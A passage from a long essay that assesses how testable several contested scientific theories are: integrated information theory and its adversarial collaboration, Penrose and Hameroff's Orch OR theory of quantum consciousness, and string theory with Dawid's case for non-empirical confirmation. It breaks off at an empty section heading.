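With more than two units, every division ties for the minimum, and the definition did not specify which one to use. Aaronson broke the tie by making half of the outputs duplicates of the others. Φ then equaled half of the system's total information. This change made the system less integrated but gave it a definite, very large Φ, which he took as a sign that the definition was fragile. With about 10¹⁴ units, which he thought existing computers could manage, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain.

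One possible objection is that real logic gates connect to only a few others. Aaronson answered that expander graphs, networks in which any group of gates connects to a larger group, can integrate information well with only three wires per gate. He was confident that such a network could have a high Φ but did not work out a full example. Another objection is that his system is feed-forward, but he could feed its outputs back in as inputs and repeat this indefinitely.

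### Tononi accepts the conscious grid

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi agreed that a large enough network of this kind would be conscious, and said that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, would be conscious. Aaronson estimates that Φ for a grid of n gates is about √n, or about 1,000 for a million gates, because cutting the grid in half breaks about that many connections. A single line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, because cutting it breaks only one connection.

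Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as it did when astronomers showed that the Earth orbits the sun. Aaronson replied that people have to know roughly what a word means before they can measure the thing it refers to. He argued that if a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, physicists would replace the thermometer. In his view, part of what people mean by "consciousness" is that humans have it and DVD players don't.

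It could be reasonable to set intuition aside if IIT had enough independent successes. Tononi offered the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, as one. It has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own, when Tononi would not let anyone assume that a grid has none.

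This objection seems right. Patients who have lost the cerebellum can report that their experience is much the same, so the cerebellum contributes little to the experience they report. Their reports cannot show whether the cerebellum had any experience of its own, and a grid cannot report anything.

Tononi also tried to make the idea of a conscious grid seem less absurd. Someone who stares at a blank wall experiences many locations and the relations between them, and he argued that a grid has the right structure to produce this experience of space. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall is different from being one, and that a rope also looks structured although a line of gates has almost no Φ. IIT researchers have since developed the idea, linking grids of neurons to the experience of space in 2019 and one-way chains to the feeling of time passing in 2024. Barrett and colleagues count this as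 an achievement that no other major theory matches. But it is accommodation rather than prediction, because everybody already knew that experience is spatial and that time seems to pass.

In 2026 Barrett and colleagues offered another defence, arguing that an inactive grid has a high Φ but only a minimal experience, because the experience is of empty space and never changes. But Aaronson's system can keep running and changing state. Barrett and colleagues also stop treating Φ as the full measure of how conscious something is, although IIT defines Φ as the quantity of consciousness.

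### What the rival theorists agreed to test

The adversarial collaboration compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The sudden amplification that starts the broadcast is called ignition. Planning began in Seattle in 2018, according to the consortium's own account, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT, and Stanislas Dehaene represented the workspace theory. They agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure, while researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

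*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 people with functional MRI, in 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields, and in 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, which faced forward, left or right and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond only to a few targets, so the researchers could study brain responses to pictures that people saw clearly but did not need for the task.

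| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mainly at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex as well | As IIT predicted. The front had information about category but almost none about orientation |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Ignition at the front when the picture appears and again when it disappears | IIT met the agreed criteria. Ignition occurred only when the picture appeared |
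| Which areas synchronize? | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the picture lasts | Later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither, on the agreed measure |

Using recordings from the internal electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy from activity at the back of the brain and about 70 percent from activity at the front, compared with 50 percent by chance. It could identify which way a face pointed about 95 percent of the time from the back, but not from the front. With MEG, accuracy for face direction at the front was 35 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected by chance, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere. To pass the test, the workspace theory needed both kinds of information to be present at the front.

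None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pattern the workspace theory predicted, with one response when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The same analysis found this pattern at 10 electrodes elsewhere, mostly in visual areas, so it was capable of detecting it. This is a serious problem for the theory, because people's experience changes when a picture disappears.

IIT's success on duration was modest. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen. IIT failed most clearly on synchronization. The visual areas synchronized only briefly and at low frequencies, mostly as part of the initial response to the picture. But this part of the test was weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared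 with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Using a different measure that they had not chosen in advance, the researchers did find brief links between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex at about the time the workspace theory predicted.

### Why both theories survived

Both sides claimed some support. The IIT group accepted that its synchronization prediction had failed but said the results favoured its view that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. The workspace group's reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, emphasizes the ignition that did occur after each picture appeared. Ferrante and colleagues followed Lakatos's approach and declined to name a winner.

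Both theories have a core idea that is hard to test directly. Each theory's proponents had added a claim about where in the brain that idea applies, and the experiment tested those claims. Either side could therefore revise its claim and keep the core idea.

The link between IIT's core and its claim about the brain is especially loose. Its supporters expect Φ to be highest at the back of the cortex because of how neurons connect there, but nobody has calculated Φ for the back or the front. They can therefore explain a failed prediction about the back by saying they misjudged where Φ is highest. A successful prediction does little to favour IIT, because recurrent processing theory also places visual consciousness at the back and doesn't use Φ. Even if every prediction had succeeded, the results would not have shown whether IIT is right about grids of logic gates.

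A better test would examine a prediction that few other theories share. According to IIT, inactive neurons can contribute to an experience because of what they could do. Disabling neurons that are already inactive should therefore change the experience, even if activity everywhere stays the same. But people can report a change only if activity somewhere in their brains changes, and then rival theories could explain the report too.

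*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments that will collect more data on brain areas from monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons more freely than in people. The experiments should test synchronization better, but their connection to Φ will be as loose as before.

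### The open letter

News reports about the first results in June 2023 annoyed many researchers by presenting IIT as a leading theory. The letter appeared on 15 September. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who co-wrote it, questioned whether IIT owed its prominence to academic acceptance or to publicity, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*.

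Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes the central argument of the signatories, who said that IIT has panpsychist commitments and might imply that even plants are conscious. They thought the label "pseudoscience" should apply until researchers could test the theory as a whole, "not just some hand-picked auxiliary components" that other theories share. They saw a duty to protect the public from misinformation, but they did not say that IIT lacked all intellectual merit.

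Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who does not support IIT, called the label inflammatory. He said the core claims are harder to test because the theory is more ambitious, but that some of its predictions about the brain are testable. Liad Mudrik, one of the collaboration's leaders, replied that her team had tested IIT and had "managed to falsify one of its predictions". Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, complained that the letter singled out IIT for a problem that rival theories share.

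Mudrik and the signatories can both be right, since her team refuted a prediction about synchronization in the brain, while the signatories want a test of the claim that consciousness is integrated information. Hoel also has a point, because Ferrante and colleagues consider the core of the workspace theory hard to test directly too. But the workspace theory does not imply, as integrated information theory does, that a grid of logic gates is conscious, so accepting it means believing less without a test.

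The label added little to this. Philosophers have no agreed test for pseudoscience, and the letter did not clearly define the word. Lau suggested that it means something with little scientific support that "masquerades" as well established. By that definition, supporters could stop a theory from being pseudoscience just by describing it more modestly. Aaronson's criticism is more useful because he identifies a specific consequence of IIT that he thinks is false. He ranked IIT in roughly the top 2 percent of mathematical theories of consciousness because most of the others were too vague to be wrong.

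### The exchanges of 2025 and 2026

Lau and his colleagues expanded their argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, and Tononi's group replied that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact", as Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. In that reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argue that the attacks reveal a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs. Even if that view failed, it would not follow that Φ measures consciousness. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, looked for lessons the field could draw from the dispute.

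The letter showed that a sizeable group of academics objected to the theory's prominence, but not that the field as a whole had rejected IIT. Seth, writing in Nautilus, cites a survey at the field's main conference in which nearly half of respondents called IIT definitely or probably promising. Calling a theory promising means judging it worth pursuing, so a respondent could do so and still think journalists had oversold it. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, still describes IIT as "empirically grounded", but notes that critics consider some of its claims unfalsifiable.

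The dispute matters most when someone wants to act on the theory. A doctor can use the perturbational complexity index without believing in Φ, because the index only has to separate conscious patients from unconscious ones, and researchers can check that on people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthesia. The conclusion that a perfect computer simulation of a person would feel almost nothing relies on the strong version of IIT, which no experiment has yet supported. Nobody can derive a prediction about a real brain from the formula until Φ is defined for systems whose next state depends on their past. A funder who wants to make the strong version testable could pay mathematicians to work out that definition.

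## Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory of consciousness

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, attributes consciousness to quantum events inside the brain's neurons. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician and physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on black holes, developed it in the 1990s with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona. The theory combines four claims from different subjects:

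1. Mathematical understanding is not a form of computation, which Penrose infers from a theorem in logic.
2. Gravity makes quantum superpositions of massive objects collapse without any observer.
3. Microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons, hold superpositions that are large enough and last long enough to collapse in this way.
4. Each such collapse is a moment of experience and affects how neurons fire.

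### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Suppose F is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), it cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose argues that a mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although F cannot prove it. Since this works for any F, he concludes that no computer program can capture what mathematicians understand.

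Most scholars reject the argument, because the reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement too. The mathematician has an advantage over F only if they know that F is consistent. This may be easy to know for a short list of axioms, but a program that reproduced all of human mathematics would probably be too complicated for anyone to see whether it ever contradicts itself. Mathematicians can also be wrong about consistency. In 1902, Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in axioms that Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, had believed were true.

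Even if the argument worked, it would not lead directly to quantum physics, because a computer with enough time and memory can calculate every probability that ordinary quantum theory predicts. The theory does not determine which outcome occurs when a superposition collapses, so Penrose looked for the non-computable element there. The outcome could not be random, because random choices would not explain mathematical insight. Penrose has not supplied a law that would determine the outcome.

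### A collapse in 25 milliseconds

Penrose argues that, because mass curves spacetime, an object in a superposition of two places puts spacetime into a superposition of two curvatures, which is unstable. He estimates how long it lasts as

t = ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. More mass or a wider separation makes E larger and the collapse faster. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached essentially the same formula earlier by a different route.

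Hameroff and Penrose originally set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second that researchers associate with consciousness. E is then 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025, or about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. This is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. The comparison suggests how well isolated the microtubules would have to be, but it doesn't refute the theory, because E only sets the speed of the collapse.

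Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, say this energy corresponds to about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the protein units that make up microtubules. They estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁹ tubulins in 10¹¹ neurons, or 10⁸ per neuron. A single superposition would therefore have to include every tubulin in 200 neurons, or some of the tubulins in many more.

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose began to use much shorter times, such as 10⁻⁷ seconds, after another laboratory reported fast oscillations in microtubules. A superposition is easier to maintain for such a short time, but according to Ma and Wang it would need about 10¹⁵ tubulins, as many as 10 million neurons contain. The theory also has to explain how events that occur 10 million times a second produce much slower brain rhythms. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that oscillations with slightly different frequencies interfere to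 produce slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do. Nobody has measured how many tubulins take part, so supporters can match the formula to almost any rhythm by changing that number.

### How quickly the brain destroys a superposition

An object's surroundings may destroy its superposition long before gravity does, through a process called decoherence. A passing particle that interacts with the object carries away information about where the object is, which is enough to remove the observable effects of the superposition.

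In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long quantum superpositions would last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all those ions in two places. Collisions with water molecules and other ions would end this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For a microtubule, Tegmark considered a moving electrical disturbance with a charge of about 1,000 electrons, in two places further apart than the tube's width of 24 nanometres. The nearest ion alone would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

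Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark's calculation did not describe their theory. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a comparison of the two views, notes that they accepted his result for whole neurons but not for microtubules. In Orch OR, the two superposed positions are about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus. The time in Tegmark's formula is inversely proportional to this separation, so replacing his 24 nanometres with 1 femtometre multiplies the time by 24 million, to about 2 microseconds. With other corrections, including one for the electrical properties of the surroundings, Hagan and colleagues reached 10 to 100 microseconds.

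The correction to the separation is fair, because Tegmark had studied a state that Orch OR does not use. But 100 microseconds is still 250 times too short for the original theory. Hagan and colleagues reached 10 to 100 milliseconds only by also assuming that the cell's energy supply keeps the water around microtubules ordered and that a gel of the protein actin extends the ordered region.

*Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) also objects that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. The formula does behave this way, because Tegmark assumes that the nearby ion's position is as exact as quantum theory allows at a given temperature. Correcting this assumption would shorten the calculated time, since a less exact position would destroy the superposition sooner.

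The newer version of Orch OR needs a superposition to last only a ten-millionth of a second, which is well within Hagan and colleagues' estimate. But Tegmark's formula describes one disturbance in one microtubule, and the decay time it gives falls in proportion to the number of displaced charges. A superposition that includes 10¹⁵ tubulins should therefore decay far sooner unless something protects it. Even if a superposition in microtubules lasted long enough, it would still be uncertain whether gravity makes it collapse.

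### The underground search for collapse

To test the formula directly, physicists would have to put a fairly heavy object in two places at once and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and others proposed using a tiny mirror with a mass of about 10⁻¹² kilograms. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) calculate that the mirror's superposition should collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. The large molecules that experimenters had by then spread over hundreds of nanometres weighed about 10⁻²³ kilograms, a hundred billion times less than the mirror.

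Donadi and colleagues looked for a side effect of collapse instead. If collapses happen at random, they should constantly jolt particles slightly, and charged particles emit radiation when jolted. The team ran a germanium detector for about 62 days in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. The detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with 506 expected from known sources.

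The amount of radiation the theory predicts depends on how widely each particle's mass is spread. A point mass would have infinite self-energy and collapse instantly, so the theory has to give the mass some width, R₀. Diósi left R₀ for experiments to determine. Penrose took it from the particle's own quantum state, which gives about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for nuclei in the cooled germanium. The theory predicts 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ / R₀³ events from collapse in this apparatus, with R₀ in metres, or about 144,000 for Penrose's width. The detector recorded only 70 more events than expected from other sources, so Penrose's version fails even if collapse caused all 70. The team concluded that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about 11 times Penrose's value.

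Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the experiment excluded only the combination of Penrose's width with Diósi's equation for random collapse. Penrose's formula gives a collapse time but no equation for the process, so by itself it predicts no radiation. Diósi's equation remains possible if R₀ is larger, and a modified equation with weaker high-frequency jolts might produce too little radiation to detect. Diósi co-wrote the paper and has an interest in this distinction, but it is correct. Two later experiments raised the lower limit on R₀. The stricter result, from the XENONnT dark matter detector, requires R₀ to be at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

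These results bear on the claim about gravity and also limit Orch OR. A mass spread over 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres is wider than a typical atom, so moving it by a femtometre barely changes how the mass is distributed. E would then be extremely small, so 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins would take far longer than 25 milliseconds to collapse. Orch OR therefore needs a different kind of collapse from the one in Diósi's equation. Penrose wanted one anyway, because his argument from Gödel requires outcomes that are not random. Until somebody writes down the equations for it, physicists can't look for its side effects and can test only the collapse time.

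### Anaesthetics in rats and mice

Hameroff's part of the theory relies heavily on anaesthesia. Anaesthetics with very different chemical structures tend to be stronger the better they dissolve in oil, which suggests that they act in similar oily pockets inside proteins. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), a sympathetic account, argues that the important pockets are in tubulin, where anaesthetics disrupt quantum effects. Supporters therefore predict that microtubule-stabilizing drugs will delay anaesthesia.

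Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with eight rats. They measured how long the anaesthetic gas isoflurane took to stop each rat from righting itself when turned on its back, before and after an injection of the stabilizer epothilone B. Isoflurane took an average of 69 seconds longer after the drug, and it took longer in seven of the eight rats. The people taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

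However, the drug sessions always came after the drug-free ones, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, over about 70 days. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds in the main group, whose sessions covered a shorter period. But when they left out eight outliers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the delay was only 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance could explain nearly all of it. In a later series of sessions, the untreated rats slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the treated rats after their injections. A better design would have given half the rats the drug and half a dummy injection over the same weeks.

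In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned mice to separate groups of 11 or 12 and gave each group a drug or salt water for two to five weeks. They found the concentration of isoflurane at which half the mice could no longer right themselves. The experimenters did not know which treatment each mouse had received.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed with the drug | Isoflurane needed with salt water |
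|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilizes them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilizes them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Not its main target | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D is closely related to the drug in the rat study, but it made the mice easier to anaesthetize, not harder. A drug that breaks down microtubules had almost the same effect. Paclitaxel slightly increased resistance, as supporters predicted, but it enters the brain poorly. The mice also received repeated doses, while the rats received only one or two, so the mouse study was not an exact replication.

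The mouse study confirms only that these drugs can change sensitivity to isoflurane. The prediction was that stabilizers would reduce sensitivity, but the drug most similar to the one used in rats increased it. Yet *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat study, says the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang write that it broadly replicated the rat result.

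The evidence from patients is also mixed. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which breast cancer patients who had taken drugs like paclitaxel needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

Isoflurane has other likely targets. The review *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* (2026) says it acts mainly on GABA-A receptors, which reduce neurons' activity. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) identifies another target. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes how defects in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, also change sensitivity. Microtubules carry materials around neurons, so a drug that affects them could change the response to isoflurane without any quantum process.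 Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be compatible with such explanations.

### Why quantum effects in microtubules are not enough

Some experiments look for quantum effects in microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes one in which energy absorbed by microtubules in solution travelled about 6.6 nanometres. The distance fell to 5.8 nanometres with the anaesthetic isoflurane and to 5.6 with another, etomidate. The experimenters suggested that the anaesthetics changed the electrical forces between parts of the protein. Even without an anaesthetic, the energy travelled only about a quarter of a microtubule's width, while Orch OR requires a single superposition across at least 200 neurons.

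Quantum effects also occur in living things without producing consciousness. Plants may use them to move energy during photosynthesis, and birds such as the robins that Wiltschko and Merkel studied may use them to sense magnetic fields. Microtubules are also in plant and liver cells, so the theory has to explain what makes those in neurons special.

The argument from Gödel could fail without affecting the other three claims, but Orch OR needs all three to be true. If each has a 50 percent chance of being true when the earlier ones hold, which is generous, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. Proof that microtubules hold superpositions of the required size and duration would raise it to 25 percent. Finding some smaller quantum effect would raise it much less, since microtubules could easily have such effects even if Orch OR is false. The rat experiment measured only how quickly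 rats lost a reflex, but Neuroscience News reported it under the headline *Study Supports Quantum Basis of Consciousness in the Brain*.

The claim about experience has the least support. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that simple forms of experience are built into spacetime and that collapse gives the brain access to them. Ma and Wang object that the theory does not specify which collapse would produce the experience of red, or why. Even an experiment that confirmed the collapse formula exactly would not answer this question.

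### What Penrose's reputation contributed

Penrose's standing probably helped Orch OR get a hearing, but its effect is hard to separate from other reasons for interest in the theory. Tegmark mentions many other quantum proposals about the mind, involving superconductivity, superfluids or electromagnetic fields, and calls Penrose's perhaps the most concrete. Critics can make calculations about a theory that specifies where a superposition is and how long it must last. The search at Gran Sasso also had a reason that did not depend on Penrose's fame, since Diósi had independently reached the same formula and written an equation that made it testable.

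The theory has also had institutional support. Hameroff is the lead organizer of a major conference on consciousness, and a Templeton World Charity Foundation programme for testing theories of consciousness included Orch OR. Khan and colleagues say Orch OR produced the only confirmatory evidence among the theories tested. That claim is hard to reconcile with the predictions that integrated information theory met in its adversarial collaboration.

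Penrose is an authority on gravity, so his reputation is a good reason to read his argument about quantum collapse. It is a much weaker reason to believe him about proteins in neurons, where Hameroff has more relevant experience. But Hameroff's knowledge of anaesthesia doesn't cover whether quantum states can survive in warm tissue, so readers have to rely on the calculations and experiments for that.

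## String theory and the free energy principle, established without a decisive test

Outsiders often complain that scientists demand tests from them that established theories have never passed. The usual example in physics is string theory, which university departments have supported for decades although no experiment has confirmed it. An example in neuroscience is the free energy principle, proposed by Karl Friston of University College London, whose statistical methods are standard in brain imaging. The complaint is justified if experts excuse faults in these two theories that they hold against Wolfram.

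### What string theory proposes

According to string theory, every particle is a tiny vibrating string, and the way it vibrates determines what kind of particle it is. A loop of string can vibrate as a graviton, the hypothetical quantum unit of gravity. The mathematics works only in ten dimensions of spacetime, so theorists suppose that six of them are curled up too small to see.

Physics World's *String theory may be inevitable as a unified theory of physics* gives the size of a string as about 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly 15 orders of magnitude below what the Large Hadron Collider can resolve. Finer resolution takes proportionally more energy, and reaching that energy with the same magnets takes a proportionally larger ring. The present ring is 27 kilometres around, so one that could resolve strings would be nearly 3,000 light-years around.

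The curled-up dimensions can take many shapes, and the shape determines which particles and forces exist. Wolchover's *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* puts the number of configurations at 10⁵⁰⁰ or more. Suppose physicists knew 26 constants of nature to ten digits each, 260 digits in all. If the configurations were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10²⁴⁰ of them would still match every digit. Theorists therefore can't rule out configurations until only ours is left and then use it to make predictions. String theory is a framework, and nobody knows which model within it describes our universe, just as Wolfram does not know which rule does.

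An experiment could still refute every string model built so far. Particles come in groups whose members the weak force can turn into one another, such as the left-handed electron and its neutrino. Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider*, point out that known string versions of the Standard Model contain only small groups, and nobody has built one with a group of five. Finding a group of five or more new particles, with nothing else new, would rule out all these versions. A charged member of such a group would typically travel a couple of centimetres before turning into an invisible neutral particle, so its track would stop inside the detector.

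Baumgart and colleagues only conjecture that string theory forbids such a group altogether, so supporters could respond by looking for a new kind of model. Failing to find one of these groups would not favour string theory, because the Standard Model has no such group either.

### The case for strings

String theory grew out of a formula that Gabriele Veneziano found in 1968 for collisions between hadrons, the family of particles that includes the proton. Hadrons turned out to consist of quarks, but the mathematics of strings, which nobody had designed to include gravity, also contained a particle with the properties of a graviton.

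In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that anomalies, the kind of inconsistency that Nguyen and Polya found in Geometric Unity, cancel in string theory. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to model a black hole and count its possible configurations. The count gave the same formula for a black hole's entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived from thermodynamics in the 1970s. This was a good kind of accommodation, because Strominger and Vafa had no adjustable number to force the match. It is less impressive than Einstein's success with Mercury, since no one has measured a black hole's entropy and the model was highly idealized.

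String theory also has uses that do not depend on strings being real. Some quantum field theories, the type of theory that describes known particles, seem to be equivalent to string theories, so a hard calculation in one may be easier in the other. The best examples have much more symmetry than the real world. Theorists have also struggled to find string theory solutions in which the universe's expansion accelerates, as ours does. Quanta Magazine's *String Theory Can Now Describe a Universe That Has Dark Energy* reports a detailed model that allows this, but in five dimensions of spacetime, one more than we observe.

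### Is string theory the only possibility?

In recent papers, physicists reverse the usual argument. They write down general conditions, such as the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, and look for formulas for collisions that satisfy them. They call this bootstrapping, and in several cases Veneziano's formula has been the only answer.

In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) reach this result with two extra assumptions. The first is ultrasoftness, which limits how strongly particles scatter at high energy. In Veneziano's formula, the scattering amplitude falls roughly as sᵗ, where s is the square of the collision energy and t is a negative number that depends on how much momentum the particles exchange. Doubling s makes the amplitude 8 times smaller at t = −3 and about 1,000 times smaller at t = −10. The fall can get steeper without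 limit, whereas ordinary quantum field theories limit its steepness. The second assumption is that certain parts of the formula are zero only where consistency forces them to be, which Cheung and colleagues call their least conservative condition.

Peter Woit, who wrote about Weinstein's Oxford lecture, calls this "sophistry" in *This Week’s Hype*. He thinks the two assumptions have no basis in observed collisions or successful theories, and that the only reason to choose them is that string theory satisfies them.

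A newer calculation gives Woit some support. Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, studied a number that measures the first correction to ordinary forces at low energy. When they fixed two other such numbers at their string values, string theory's value for the first came within about 0.0001 of the smallest their computer search allowed, which suggested that string theory might be the exact minimum. But they then constructed a formula with the same two fixed values and a lower value for the first. Veneziano's formula became the unique minimum only when they also assumed a form of ultrasoftness, so the result seems to depend largely on that assumption.

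Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, do without it. They start from a quantum field theory with the maximum amount of supersymmetry, add a condition on collisions of six particles, and find that the allowed values converge on Veneziano's. They write that their results "strongly suggest" uniqueness, but they do not prove it. The calculation also leaves out gravity and covers only the simplest contributions to each collision. Woit objects that field theories of this kind already make sense at short distances, so they do not need strings. Pedro Vieira, who worked on an early bootstrap paper, told Wolchover that the result probably extends to real particles but may be impossible to prove for them.

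Other physicists question the assumption, shared by all these papers, that collisions in flat space are meaningful at the smallest scales. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival theory of gravity, thinks spacetime may fluctuate too wildly there for such collisions to mean anything. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, answers that any complete theory should still predict what happens in flat space. That is a reasonable demand, but a theory could meet it without satisfying the papers' other assumptions.

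Researchers also need time to check such results. Physics World reported an earlier uniqueness argument by Cheung, Remmen and Aaron Hillman under a headline suggesting that string theory may be inevitable. The 2025 paper says that an earlier argument, apparently this one, relied on a property that researchers now know often fails.

### Dawid's argument for confidence without experiment

The philosopher Richard Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, gives three arguments that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before any experiment supports it. The first is that scientists have looked hard for alternatives and found none. The second is that the theory explains things it was not designed to explain. The third is that earlier theories in the same field with similar advantages tended to succeed once experiments could test them.

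All three are supposed to show that few other theories could fit the facts. If only one theory fits and physicists have found it, they have the right one. Suppose, with invented figures, that either one theory fits or ten do, and that physicists have found one of them at random. Someone who starts out 20 percent confident that only one fits should give the theory a 28 percent chance of being right. If decades without an alternative are four times as likely when only one fits, that chance rises to 55 percent. For someone who starts out 1 percent confident, it rises only from about 11 to 13 percent.

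The disagreement is therefore largely about which starting beliefs are plausible. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Dawid replied in 2020 that the ones the argument needs are plausible in a successful field. That makes the field's record important, and *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) treats the third argument as essentially sensible advice to check whether such criteria have worked before.

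In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Carlo Rovelli (2016) objects that a theory lacks alternatives only under certain assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, which Rovelli works on, also call their theory the only game in town, because they make different assumptions. He also lists expectations of string theorists that failed, including new particles and tiny black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, and departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre. The string theorist Joe Polchinski still put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5 percent.

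Rovelli is right that these failures count against string theory, but "dramatically", the word he uses for the missing supersymmetric particles, seems too strong, because string theory never required those particles to be light enough for that collider to produce. He does not mention that the search for alternatives depends on who gets hired. If most jobs go to string theorists, fewer people look for alternatives, and a failure to find any is weaker evidence that none exist. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) warns that string theorists may find Dawid's arguments attractive as a justification for their theory's dominance.

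Dawid writes that no theory in any science has ever been conclusively established by such arguments, and that none of the three is enough by itself. In a more recent article, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, he says that string theorists now often defend their work as worth pursuing and say less about whether it is correct. Dawid's arguments seem more than sufficient to justify pursuing string theory, but they are too weak to justify accepting it, and 98.5 percent is hard to justify by any of them.

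### What physicists said in the 2026 survey

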